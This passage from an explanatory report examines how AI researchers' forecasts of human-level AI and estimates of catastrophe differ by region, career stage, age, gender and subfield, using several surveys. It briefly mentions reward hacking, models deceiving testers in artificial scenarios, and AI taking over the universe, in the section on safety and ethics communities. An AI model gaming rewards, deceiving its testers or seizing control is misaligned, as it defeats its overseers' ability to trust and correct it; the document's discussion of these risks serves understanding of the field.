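If the chance of extinction given HLMI is 5%, the first term cannot exceed 5%, even for someone certain that HLMI is coming. A respondent who answers 10% to the direct question must then either expect at least another 5% from less capable AI or be counting something extra, such as a permanent loss of power that falls short of extinction and that they had not thought of as "extremely bad". Medians for a group need not follow the equation exactly, but earlier dates alone do not explain the doubling well.

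The doubling may also reflect only a small difference in opinion, so it doesn't show that researchers educated in Asia are twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many give 5% or 10% and few give 7%. Across the whole survey, the share who gave at least 10% was 47%, 51% or 41%, depending on the wording. Because that split is so close to even, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people in every hundred change their answer.

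### Familiarity, priority and particular fears

In the 2019 survey, respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (first time hearing of it) to 4 (had worked on it). Those with first degrees from the US averaged 2.48, and those with first degrees from China averaged 1.98. The groups had only 56 and 42 people, so the 0.50-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.44 points. Within these two groups, country of degree accounts for about 5% of the variance in familiarity, about as much as the strongest traits in the NLP Metasurvey. The averages for Asia as a whole (2.16) and North America (2.45) are too close to tell apart.

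The less familiar groups were not less concerned. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable difference between people educated in Asia, Europe and the US in how much they thought society should prioritise AI safety research. The Chinese-educated group rated "value alignment", which the survey described as making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, as more important than the US-educated group did (2.53 against 2.19 out of 3). Those averages come from 23 and 31 people, so the difference is only suggestive, but the average for Asia as a whole was also higher than for North America.

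The regions differed more on surveillance. Researchers with European degrees rated the prevention of mass surveillance at 2.81, those with US degrees at 2.50 and those with Chinese degrees at 2.10. The European-educated group was also the most opposed to colleagues building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support), it averaged −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the US-educated group and +0.21 for the Chinese-educated group. All three groups opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, the European-educated most and the Chinese-educated least. In 2019, there was better evidence for a regional divide over the state's use of AI than over AI escaping human control.

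### What researchers inside China think

Surveys of a single country can reach people who do not publish at the big international conferences. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid responses in China between May and July 2021. They released the questionnaire publicly and shared it on the social media platform WeChat, so the sample was not random, and only 29% of participants were AI scholars or worked in AI development. The survey used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence.

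Of all participants, 68% said that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans and 77% said that people should develop it anyway. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. The sample also included 63 people with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies. Of those who answered, 72% saw an existential risk and 79% favoured development. AI professionals in general were somewhat less likely than other participants to see an existential risk. The question was yes-or-no, so someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have said yes. This means the 68% can't be compared with the ESPAI medians.

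Zeng and Sun seem to contradict ESPAI on dates, mostly because of how they added up the answers. They concluded that Chinese participants expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad, because the total reached about 90% of participants only when it included the answer "after 2120", whereas an earlier international survey had reached its 90% mark around 2109. This comparison is weak because a total that includes every date and "after 2120" counts everyone who thinks strong AI will ever arrive, and would be the same if all of them expected it next year. The most popular single answer was 2050, which is close to the forecast of 30 years that the Asian group gave in 2016.

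The views of researchers in India and Japan are harder to determine because the published ESPAI tables for 2023 group them with China under "Asia". There is no obvious reason why graduates of Indian universities should think like graduates of Chinese ones. Zeng and Sun's fieldwork took place before ChatGPT was released, so it cannot show what Chinese researchers think now.

More recent evidence consists mainly of statements by prominent individuals. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, all leaders of the Chinese AI safety body CnAISDA, have warned that superhuman AI could be deadly. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence and was looking for encouraging signs. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes the Chinese scholars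 who have raised existential risk as an influential minority. Zeng appears in both documents and is the same Zeng as in the 2021 survey. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese concern comes through him, and his views may not be typical.

### Is the Bay Area different?

People who discuss AI risk often treat the San Francisco Bay Area as a separate region because it has its own social circles and many frontier labs. The surveys can't show whether views there differ, because their published results go no finer than the country. A moderate difference would also be hard to detect. Suppose 60% of Bay Area researchers and 50% of other American researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance. A survey would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. In ESPAI 2023, only 414 people with a North American first degree contributed to the HLMI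 forecast.

A larger sample alone would not separate the effect of place from that of employer. If Bay Area researchers turned out to be more worried, the cause could be the labs, the people who move there to join them, or the views researchers hear socially. A fairer test would compare academics at Berkeley and Stanford with academics in other American cities, and lab staff in San Francisco with staff of the same company in New York or London. Papers list their authors' affiliations, so a survey team could draw such a sample without much difficulty.

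### Do researchers follow their public or their government?

Regional differences may arise because researchers absorb the attitudes of the public around them. Polls suggest that publics differ, but their questions are rarely the same. Henshall (2023) reported in TIME that 62% of US voters were concerned about AI and 21% excited, and that 91% of respondents in a Chinese survey by Zeng backed mandatory safety and ethics frameworks. A person can be excited about AI and still want rules for it, so these figures don't show which public is more afraid.

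Researchers also disagree sharply with the public in their own country. In the 2019 survey, researchers working in the US gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73 out of 3, while the American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with ratings of 1.77 and 1.06. These gaps show that researchers do not simply adopt the views of the people around them, but national opinion could still have some influence by shifting both groups in the same direction from different starting points.

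National policy is another possible explanation, but the timing doesn't fit it well. In 2016, nine years before CnAISDA was founded, the Asian group already expected HLMI much sooner. Individual Chinese scientists were thinking about the subject even earlier. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that in 2015 Tiejun Huang, later a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued that no fundamental barrier prevented a machine from matching the human brain, and that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans. In addition, many ESPAI respondents educated in Asia were living under other governments.

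Policy probably has more influence on what scientists say in public. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily ran an interview, *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, in which Zeng argued for putting safety first. Chinese scientists can evidently voice this worry without defying the state. It is much harder to know how many would voice a worry the state disliked, such as one about surveillance at home, so their public statements are weaker evidence on that subject than anonymous answers.

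### Could subfield or translation explain the gap?

If countries favoured different kinds of AI research, a regional gap might really be a gap between subfields. The most visible difference of this kind concerns language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Chinese scientists who doubt that these models can lead to general AI. Such doubts should make people expect HLMI later, yet the Asian group expects it sooner. The doubters may have more faith in other methods, and CSET urges readers to take China's alternative projects seriously. Prominent scientists outside China have made similar criticisms, so the doubts are not distinctively Chinese.

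Translation complicates comparisons between Chinese and English documents. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". According to a translator's note from CSET, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition, so an article saying that such AI is close could be making a modest claim. This ambiguity cannot explain much of the ESPAI gap, because ESPAI gave every respondent the same definition of HLMI. Some respondents who spoke English as a second language may still have missed parts of that definition, such as the instruction to think about feasibility and not adoption.

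### Habits with scales and probabilities

People also use rating scales differently. Some choose high numbers whatever the question, some favour the ends of the scale and some the middle. If these habits vary by culture, two groups with identical opinions will give different answers. Anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases that everyone rates, can help to correct for this, but researchers can already run a few checks on the existing data.

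Zhang and colleagues asked about 13 AI problems on the same scale from 0 to 3. Averaged over all 13, the Chinese-educated group scored 2.40 and the US-educated group 2.38. If one group generally chose higher numbers, these averages would be further apart, and if the Chinese-educated group preferred the middle of the scale, its average would be closer to 1.5. Each group scored some problems higher than the other group did, as we would expect if their opinions really differed. The Chinese-educated group also gave higher trust ratings to 17 of the 21 organisations, including Facebook. Since it didn't generally give higher ratings on the 13 problems, its greater trust is probably real.

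The 2016 forecasts allow a similar check. If people educated in Asia simply named earlier dates for everything, the gap between their forecasts and those of people educated in North America should be about the same in proportion for every job. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years, but for shop assistants the Asian group said 10 years and the North American group said 20. For AI researchers, the Asian group said 109 years, the North American group 124 and Europeans 80. Few people answered each of these questions, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but they vary too much for a general habit of naming earlier dates to be a convincing explanation.

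A group that tends to give higher probabilities to any unlikely event would also give a higher chance of extinction on the direct question. On the five-outcome question, the answers have to add up to 100, so this habit could not raise all of them, and the difference between groups might shrink or vanish. This is the pattern in ESPAI 2023, where the Asian group's median was twice as high on the direct question and identical on the five-outcome question. The direct question's wider definition of disaster could also have produced this pattern.

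The same habit of giving high probabilities could explain part of the regional gap in dates. It would make someone look like an early forecaster when the question asks for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. It would not obviously bring the date forward when the question fixes the probability at 50% and asks for a number of years. If the regional gap is equally large in both formats, this habit is not the cause. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone could compare the two.

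## Do career stage, age and gender matter?

Seniority makes much less difference than region in the same surveys, but people often use it to dismiss views they dislike. One common claim is that senior researchers defend the methods on which they built their reputations. If so, the most cited researchers should worry least about AI, because they would have the most to regret. The claim doesn't imply anything definite about dates, since a pioneer of deep learning may expect it to reach HLMI soon, while someone known for older methods may expect it to stall.

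Junior researchers face the opposite charge, that they follow fashion or say what suits potential employers. If so, their answers should change faster than senior researchers' when opinion in the field shifts in either direction. Senior researchers may also be freer to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the company. A doctoral student hoping for a job there has more to lose. This difference in freedom would make senior researchers look more worried than junior ones in the news, but not in a confidential survey.

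Another theory is about age and dates. It holds that older forecasters expect great breakthroughs to arrive just in time for them to benefit.

### Seniority in the surveys

In ESPAI 2023, neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. Grace and colleagues also found that 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The share was 62% among those with at least 100 citations, 59% among those with at least 1,000 and 56% among those with at least 10,000. The most cited researchers were less likely to respond, but those who did were about as worried as other respondents. That counts against the idea that people with a large stake in the field play down its dangers.

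Time in the field shows more of a pattern. The table gives this share for people who started their PhD at least 5, 10 or 20 years before the survey, and for people who had spent at least that long in their current field.

| | 5+ years | 10+ years | 20+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since starting a PhD | 58.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| In current field | 54.4% | 51.4% | 48.0% |

Each group includes the ones to its right, so the table understates the difference between newcomers and veterans. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half the sample is in the "5+ years" group, the share among newcomers must be about 61%, since the average of 61% and 54% is close to the overall 58%. That would be 13 points higher than the share among people with 20 years in the field.

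Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. This seems right for citations but may be too strong for time in the field, because the groups were small. The comparison of HLMI forecasts by time in the field included only 208 people, so the 20-year group probably contained a few dozen at most. A share of 48% among 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is larger than the gap.

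### What a non-significant result can hide

A result is not significant when chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the one observed. This can happen because there is no real difference or because the sample is too small to show one. The range of effects that fit the data is more informative, and the 2016 survey gives enough detail to calculate it.

Grace and colleagues used a regression to predict the logarithm of each person's wait for HLMI. They measured seniority in years since starting a PhD and rescaled it, so the coefficient shows the effect of being one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more senior. The coefficient was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131. Converting from logarithms, e^0.097 is about 1.10, so more senior people expected to wait about 10% longer. The 95% range for the coefficient is:

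0.097 ± 1.96 × 0.131 = −0.16 to 0.35

This corresponds to a wait between 15% shorter and 42% longer. For two researchers two standard deviations apart, one clearly senior and one clearly junior, the range is from 27% shorter to twice as long. More citations were associated with a wait about 10% shorter, with a range from 30% shorter to 17% longer.

The 2016 data do not rule out an effect of career stage on HLMI forecasts, but they make it unlikely that career stage matters as much as region, where the gap was nearly threefold. Senior researchers tend to have more citations, which makes it harder for a regression to separate the effects of career stage and citations and widens the ranges for both.

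None of this tests whether senior people speak more freely. If they do, we would expect a small gap in confidential answers, but we would expect the same under the simpler explanation that seniority doesn't matter. A proper test would compare what the same people say in public and in private.

### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

The theory about older forecasters is known as the Maes–Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named it in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched each forecaster's seventieth birthday. Kelly says nobody kept the data.

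Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They started with 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and kept the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They then calculated the gap between each predicted arrival date and the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, most gaps would be close to zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were five years or less. About nine would have been that small by chance if the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, so the predictions show little clustering.

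A weaker version of the law is that people expect AI before they die. A count in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, an online discussion of such forecasts, found that 19 of 46 forecasters expected AI within their lifetimes. It used each person's first prediction and assumed a lifespan of about 80 years.

Forecasters' ages also had practically no correlation (−0.017) with how long they expected to wait for AI, according to AI Impacts' analysis of a version of the same dataset. If everyone expected AI at the end of their life, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a forecaster ten years older would predict a wait ten years shorter. AI Impacts adds that the law may still apply to predictions of mind uploading, because the supposed motive is the hope of escaping death, and uploading would offer that escape more directly.

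Armstrong and Sotala also concluded in their 2012 paper that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original claim. The error does not affect the lifetime test, which did not use that column.

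The test has limited reach today because it used public predictions made up to 2012, by people who had chosen to make one. The weaker version of the law is also almost impossible to check when the expected wait is short. ESPAI respondents in 2023 expected HLMI in 24 years, which is within the likely lifetime of nearly everyone under 55, whatever their motives.

### Age, career stage and cohort

Even a clear gap between older and younger researchers would be hard to interpret. People's views may change with age or career stage. They may also reflect a cohort, a group of people born or trained at about the same time.

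Age and career stage are the easier pair to separate. Two researchers who were both 45 in 2023 could have had very different careers. One might have begun a doctorate in machine learning in 2003, when neural networks were out of fashion, and the other might have switched from physics to AI in 2016, after deep learning had taken over. If people like these two give different answers, age cannot be the reason. In the ESPAI table, the share at all three thresholds is four to seven points lower for time in the current field than for time since starting a PhD. Having been in the field for a long time may therefore matter more than being an older academic, although the groups are too small to be confident.

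But the first researcher has both more experience and an older training, and a single survey cannot show which of them matters. Years in the field are simply the survey year minus the year of entry, so everyone with 20 years' experience in 2023 entered in 2003. Age and year of birth are tied together in the same way. Suppose that P(doom) changes by *a* points with each year of age and by *c* points with each later year of birth. In a single survey, the gap between people born in 1960 and people born in 1990 is:

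gap = 30a − 30c

If the older group's average is six points lower, each year of age might lower P(doom) by 0.2 points, with year of birth having no effect. Or each later year of birth might raise it by 0.2 points, with age having no effect. Age could even raise it by 0.3 points a year, if each later year of birth raised it by 0.5. All three would produce the same six-point gap, so a larger sample would not help to show which is right.

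Surveys from different years help somewhat to separate the effects of age, cohort and events. Ageing and generational change are too slow to explain the jump in ESPAI's HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023, so recent events must have changed many people's minds. Following the same people is more informative because their years of birth and training stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers 49 researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. The group's combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57, although the researchers were three years older. The change was not statistically significant, and while cohort cannot explain it, ageing, events or chance could.

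A more precise test would compare people who entered the field just before deep learning became dominant with people who entered just after. They would be almost the same age and have almost the same experience, so a jump in opinion between the two groups would suggest that their training was the cause.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, are the best-known case of researchers with similar training and opposed views on AI risk. Of the three, only LeCun is not worried. All of them worked on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most of the field had given up on the approach. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton in Toronto and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs.

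Hinton and Bengio helped build deep learning, and both became publicly alarmed about AI around 2023, so not everyone who built it defends it. Their training had ended long before then, so it can't fully explain their alarm, and something later must have changed their minds.

However, three people tell us almost nothing about the tendency of a whole generation. If 80% of their generation were sceptics, a random group of three would contain no more than one sceptic about 10% of the time. One sceptic in three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Even that range assumes the three were chosen at random, whereas people cite them because they disagree. They also differ in other ways, including age (Hinton was born in 1947, LeCun in 1960 and Bengio in 1964) and employer, so background could still partly explain their disagreement.

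### Gender

Grace and colleagues report that women in ESPAI 2023 generally gave less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but do not say how much less. The finding is based on a few dozen women, because they looked up the gender of a random sample of 369 respondents and about one in ten was a woman. They also tested whether several traits were related to predictions of when HLMI would arrive and how it would turn out. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, so a single result like this needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

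The 2016 survey is even less informative. Women expected HLMI about 22% sooner than men, but the data are consistent with anything from 64% sooner to 68% later. Only about 5% of respondents were women.

The University College London survey of 2024 has many more women, at 18% of respondents. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most about AI, 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Several hundred women answered, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected marginalised researchers to have different priorities because of their position in society, and women may well have more reason than men to fear algorithms that discriminate. Women may also be more likely to work on bias, in which case their choice of subfield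 would partly explain the difference.

Despite the doubling, the gender difference is small. More than nine in ten women named something other than bias, and gender accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance in who named it.

The gap between men and women is larger when experts are asked about AI's overall effect. The Pew Research Center's 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 experts in the US in 2024 and found that 63% of the men but 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. By a rough calculation, gender accounts for about 5% of the variance in those answers. That is close to the share explained by the strongest traits in the NLP Metasurvey, where men were also more optimistic about their field's future impact.

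These results are consistent if women in AI tend to expect less benefit from it and worry more about unfairness, but are not more afraid of extinction. The ESPAI result suggests they may be slightly less afraid of extinction than men are. Whether women or men appear more worried therefore depends on whether the question is about a risk like biased hiring systems or about human extinction.

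## Does subfield shape opinion, or do worried people choose certain subfields?

People choose their subfield, unlike their region, age or gender, and they may choose it because of what they already think about AI. A student who believes AI could kill everyone has a reason to go into AI safety. The few safety researchers in Field's survey were far more worried than the academics or the industry staff, but they could have been more worried before they started working on safety.

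Four communities do most of the arguing about AI risk: AI safety researchers, AI ethics researchers, forecasters, and mainstream machine learning researchers, who mostly try to make systems more capable. They study different things and disagree about what counts as evidence.

### What would persuade each community?

AI safety grew out of philosophical writing on existential risk, above all by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roytburg and Miller (2025) recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into a technical agenda in 2016. One of the 2016 paper's five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Safety researchers look for such failures by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave. If a model deceives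 its testers in an artificial scenario, these researchers tend to treat that as a warning about more capable future models.

AI ethics researchers study harms that systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring. Their main tool is the sociotechnical audit, which examines a system together with its data, the institution that uses it and the people it affects. Someone looking for evidence of harm to actual people will not find it in a scenario about superintelligence. Ethics researchers also ask whose interests a system's goal serves, while safety researchers ask whether the system will pursue the goal its designers meant.

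Ethics researchers commonly argue that focusing on speculative catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers commonly object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Both complaints are largely about priorities, so knowing that a researcher accepts one doesn't reveal their P(doom).

It is also hard to separate AI safety from AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. An audit of a biased hiring system would then qualify, but they argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Mainstream researchers may care less about the distinction. The 2023 ESPAI survey included a question on whether society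 should give safety research more priority, and half of the respondents saw an extra example about measuring and reducing bias. The example made no detectable difference to the answers, and 70% of respondents overall wanted safety research to have more priority.

Mainstream machine learning researchers have traditionally trusted results that others can check today. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026), an academic AI researcher and game theorist, recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where he saw three main groups: people from the tech industry, academics like himself, and futurists. He was taken aback when a woman he had never met opened a conversation by asking, "So when do you think the intelligence explosion will happen?" The futurists reasoned from very abstract frameworks, while the academics disliked speculation because their field had promised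 too much before. Those broken promises had led to the "AI winters", periods when AI research had a bad reputation, and researchers responded by stressing rigorous results over predictions.

This is one person's memory of an event nine years earlier, but it fits some of ESPAI's results. In 2023 Grace and colleagues showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, so accepting the safety community's argument does not necessarily give a researcher a reason to change subject.

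Subfield within mainstream AI seems to matter little for forecasts. The published ESPAI comparisons don't include subfield, but they include venue, which is a rough substitute. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML and authors from the four venues added to the survey in 2023 gave HLMI dates only about three months apart.

Conitzer finds people harder to sort now. Academics remain a little more cautious, he writes, but AI can already do so much that worrying about it takes less speculation. In October 2026 he attended an event run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others' suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with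 space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were picturing different futures. Everyone there was sceptical about going ahead, so people at the same safety event can evidently share a worry and still have very different ideas of the danger.

Superforecasters have excellent records in tournaments about short-range questions. Their case for being trusted rests on that accuracy rather than on knowledge of AI. The record is evidence of skill, but nobody has a record on questions that resolve in 2100.

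### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety and ethics research are by looking at who co-writes papers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled each paper using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and labelled authors by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

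It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a collaboration across the divide lowers the rate for both communities but counts only once in the total. The three percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between two safety authors there were about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the two sides:

safety: 100 ÷ (100 + 36) = 73.5%

ethics: 77 ÷ (77 + 36) ≈ 68%

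overall: (100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

If these authors had chosen collaborators without regard to community, only about half of the collaborations would have been within a single community, so they strongly prefer to work with their own.

But this arithmetic has no third category, and Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as "mixed". The 83% figure must either exclude them or assign each of them to one side. Either way, it overstates the separation, since many of the researchers have worked on both subjects. The keyword labels add error in the other direction, because a single stray term can cause a pure safety paper to be labeled mixed and make its author appear to link the two fields.

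Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration arises because a few authors have very many co-authors, whatever their field. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a real but not enormous gap.

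Co-authorship doesn't measure opinion. Two researchers could have the same P(doom) and never write a paper together because one studies facial recognition and the other reward hacking. The study also covers only conference papers, and a lot of safety research is never published at a conference.

Safety researchers often publish first on preprint servers, the online forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains why. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in this field. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already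 worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

The distrust is mutual. Krueger said that until recently most academics regarded the alignment community as very fringe, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter. Researchers in natural language processing also complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. If so, the two groups can disagree about a result partly because they have read different papers. For example, most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, an idea from AI safety.

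### How do people end up in AI safety?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the AI safety community as having an epistemic culture, meaning shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where this culture forms: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They did not examine AI ethics or mainstream machine learning in similar depth, so their work can't show that safety is unusual, and other fields also have favourite journals, funders and prizes.

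They begin with an imagined student whose path they consider very close to real ones. She studies computer science at an American university and cares about the ethics of technology. A student group introduces her to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, she finds forums that debate how AI will shape the future, and she chooses a career in reducing the risks from AI. She then joins a company that builds language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers from the forums.

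Selection and socialisation are both at work at every step of this story. The student would not have joined the group without some prior interest, but she had no particular view about extinction at the time. By the time she answers a survey, she has spent years with people who take the danger seriously. Whether she was "already worried" therefore depends on which date is meant.

Funding and friendships make the community more close-knit. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In the Bay Area, safety researchers commonly have friends, former colleagues and partners at other safety organisations or frontier labs. Applications to MATS, a training programme, rose about twentyfold in three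 years, and its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. With so many applicants to choose from, MATS could favour those who share its mentors' outlook, but the article gives no evidence about how it chooses.

Most people in a field can be worried about AI even if working there has changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical 1,000 students are worried about AI, and that 20% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into safety. The safety field then has 29 members, of whom 20 (69%) are worried, compared with 8% of the students who went elsewhere.

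If the evidence or their colleagues convince three of the nine unworried members, the share who are worried rises to 79%. If those three instead decide that the subject is overblown and leave, it rises to 77%. Someone surveying the field afterward could not tell which had happened. To find out, researchers would have to ask people for their views before they join and contact them again after they leave.

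### Are people who have thought more about AI more worried?

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, those who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little.

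As with the regional medians, the difference is smaller than it sounds. People favour round numbers, so a median of 9% means that about half of the group put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. A rough calculation from the survey's overall results suggests that about 45% of those who had not thought about it a lot did the same, a gap of only about five percentage points.

Another result in the same article is much more dramatic but probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. That would put the first group's median above 10%, but another table gives it as 5%. Both the preprint and the October 2025 journal version contain this conflict.

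The 71% also fits badly with the survey's overall result. It would mean about 790 people, and the 34% would add about 210, for a total of 1,000. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or roughly 1,030 people, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Almost none of the remaining 970 respondents could then have done so, which is hard to believe. Swapping the columns would not solve the problem, since both groups have a median of 5%. The comparison of 9% with 5% is safer to use because it comes from different questions and does not depend on either table.

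Even that comparison doesn't show that thinking about AI makes people worry. Grace and colleagues point out that more thought should improve a prediction, but that people may think about a topic because it already concerns them. Worried people may also remember their thinking better or count more of it. But if thinking hard about AI strongly favoured one conclusion, the two groups' views should differ more than they do.

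### What does a survey of safety leaders measure?

The most worried respondents are people who have made the subject their career. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some respondents added that disempowerment would not necessarily be a disaster if human values survive, and one put extinction alone below 10%.

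The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median for an extremely bad outcome, so the gathering included almost no one from the less worried half of the wider field. The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve their attention. Answers still varied widely, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and the highest at 95%.

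Critics objected that the selection was narrower than that. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle, told them to read memos by its central members, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders. He guessed that the circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. His example was the survey's clearest result, in which 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Several of the memos had promoted that cause.

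An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk. He denied that the memos had much influence. The team had recommended a few at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and he thought many people had answered before reading them. He accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic claimed, and he admitted he lacked full data. The dates on which people answered and opened the memos would largely settle this, because people who answered before opening the memos could not have been influenced by reading them.

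Another critic listed groups that think differently, including academic machine learning researchers, people around MIRI and campaigners for a pause. He worried less about who got in than about averaging the answers of a few real leaders with those of many other attendees. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups on his list were decently represented. A third commenter noted that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to enter the field, so the survey's median date of 2033 also reflects selection.

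Selection of this kind can distort relationships as well as averages. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. People who expect AGI late are unlikely to attend unless something else worries them a great deal, so the late forecasters who attended are probably more worried than late forecasters in general. The link between expecting AGI soon and giving a high risk estimate could therefore be considerably stronger in the wider field.

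### Four months of argument

If safety work makes people worried mainly by exposing them to good arguments, sceptics who hear those arguments at length should become more worried. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to test this. It ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

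Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups so that the two could debate each other. Everyone then gave a final individual forecast. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to persuade, and typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

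Grace and colleagues quote these medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

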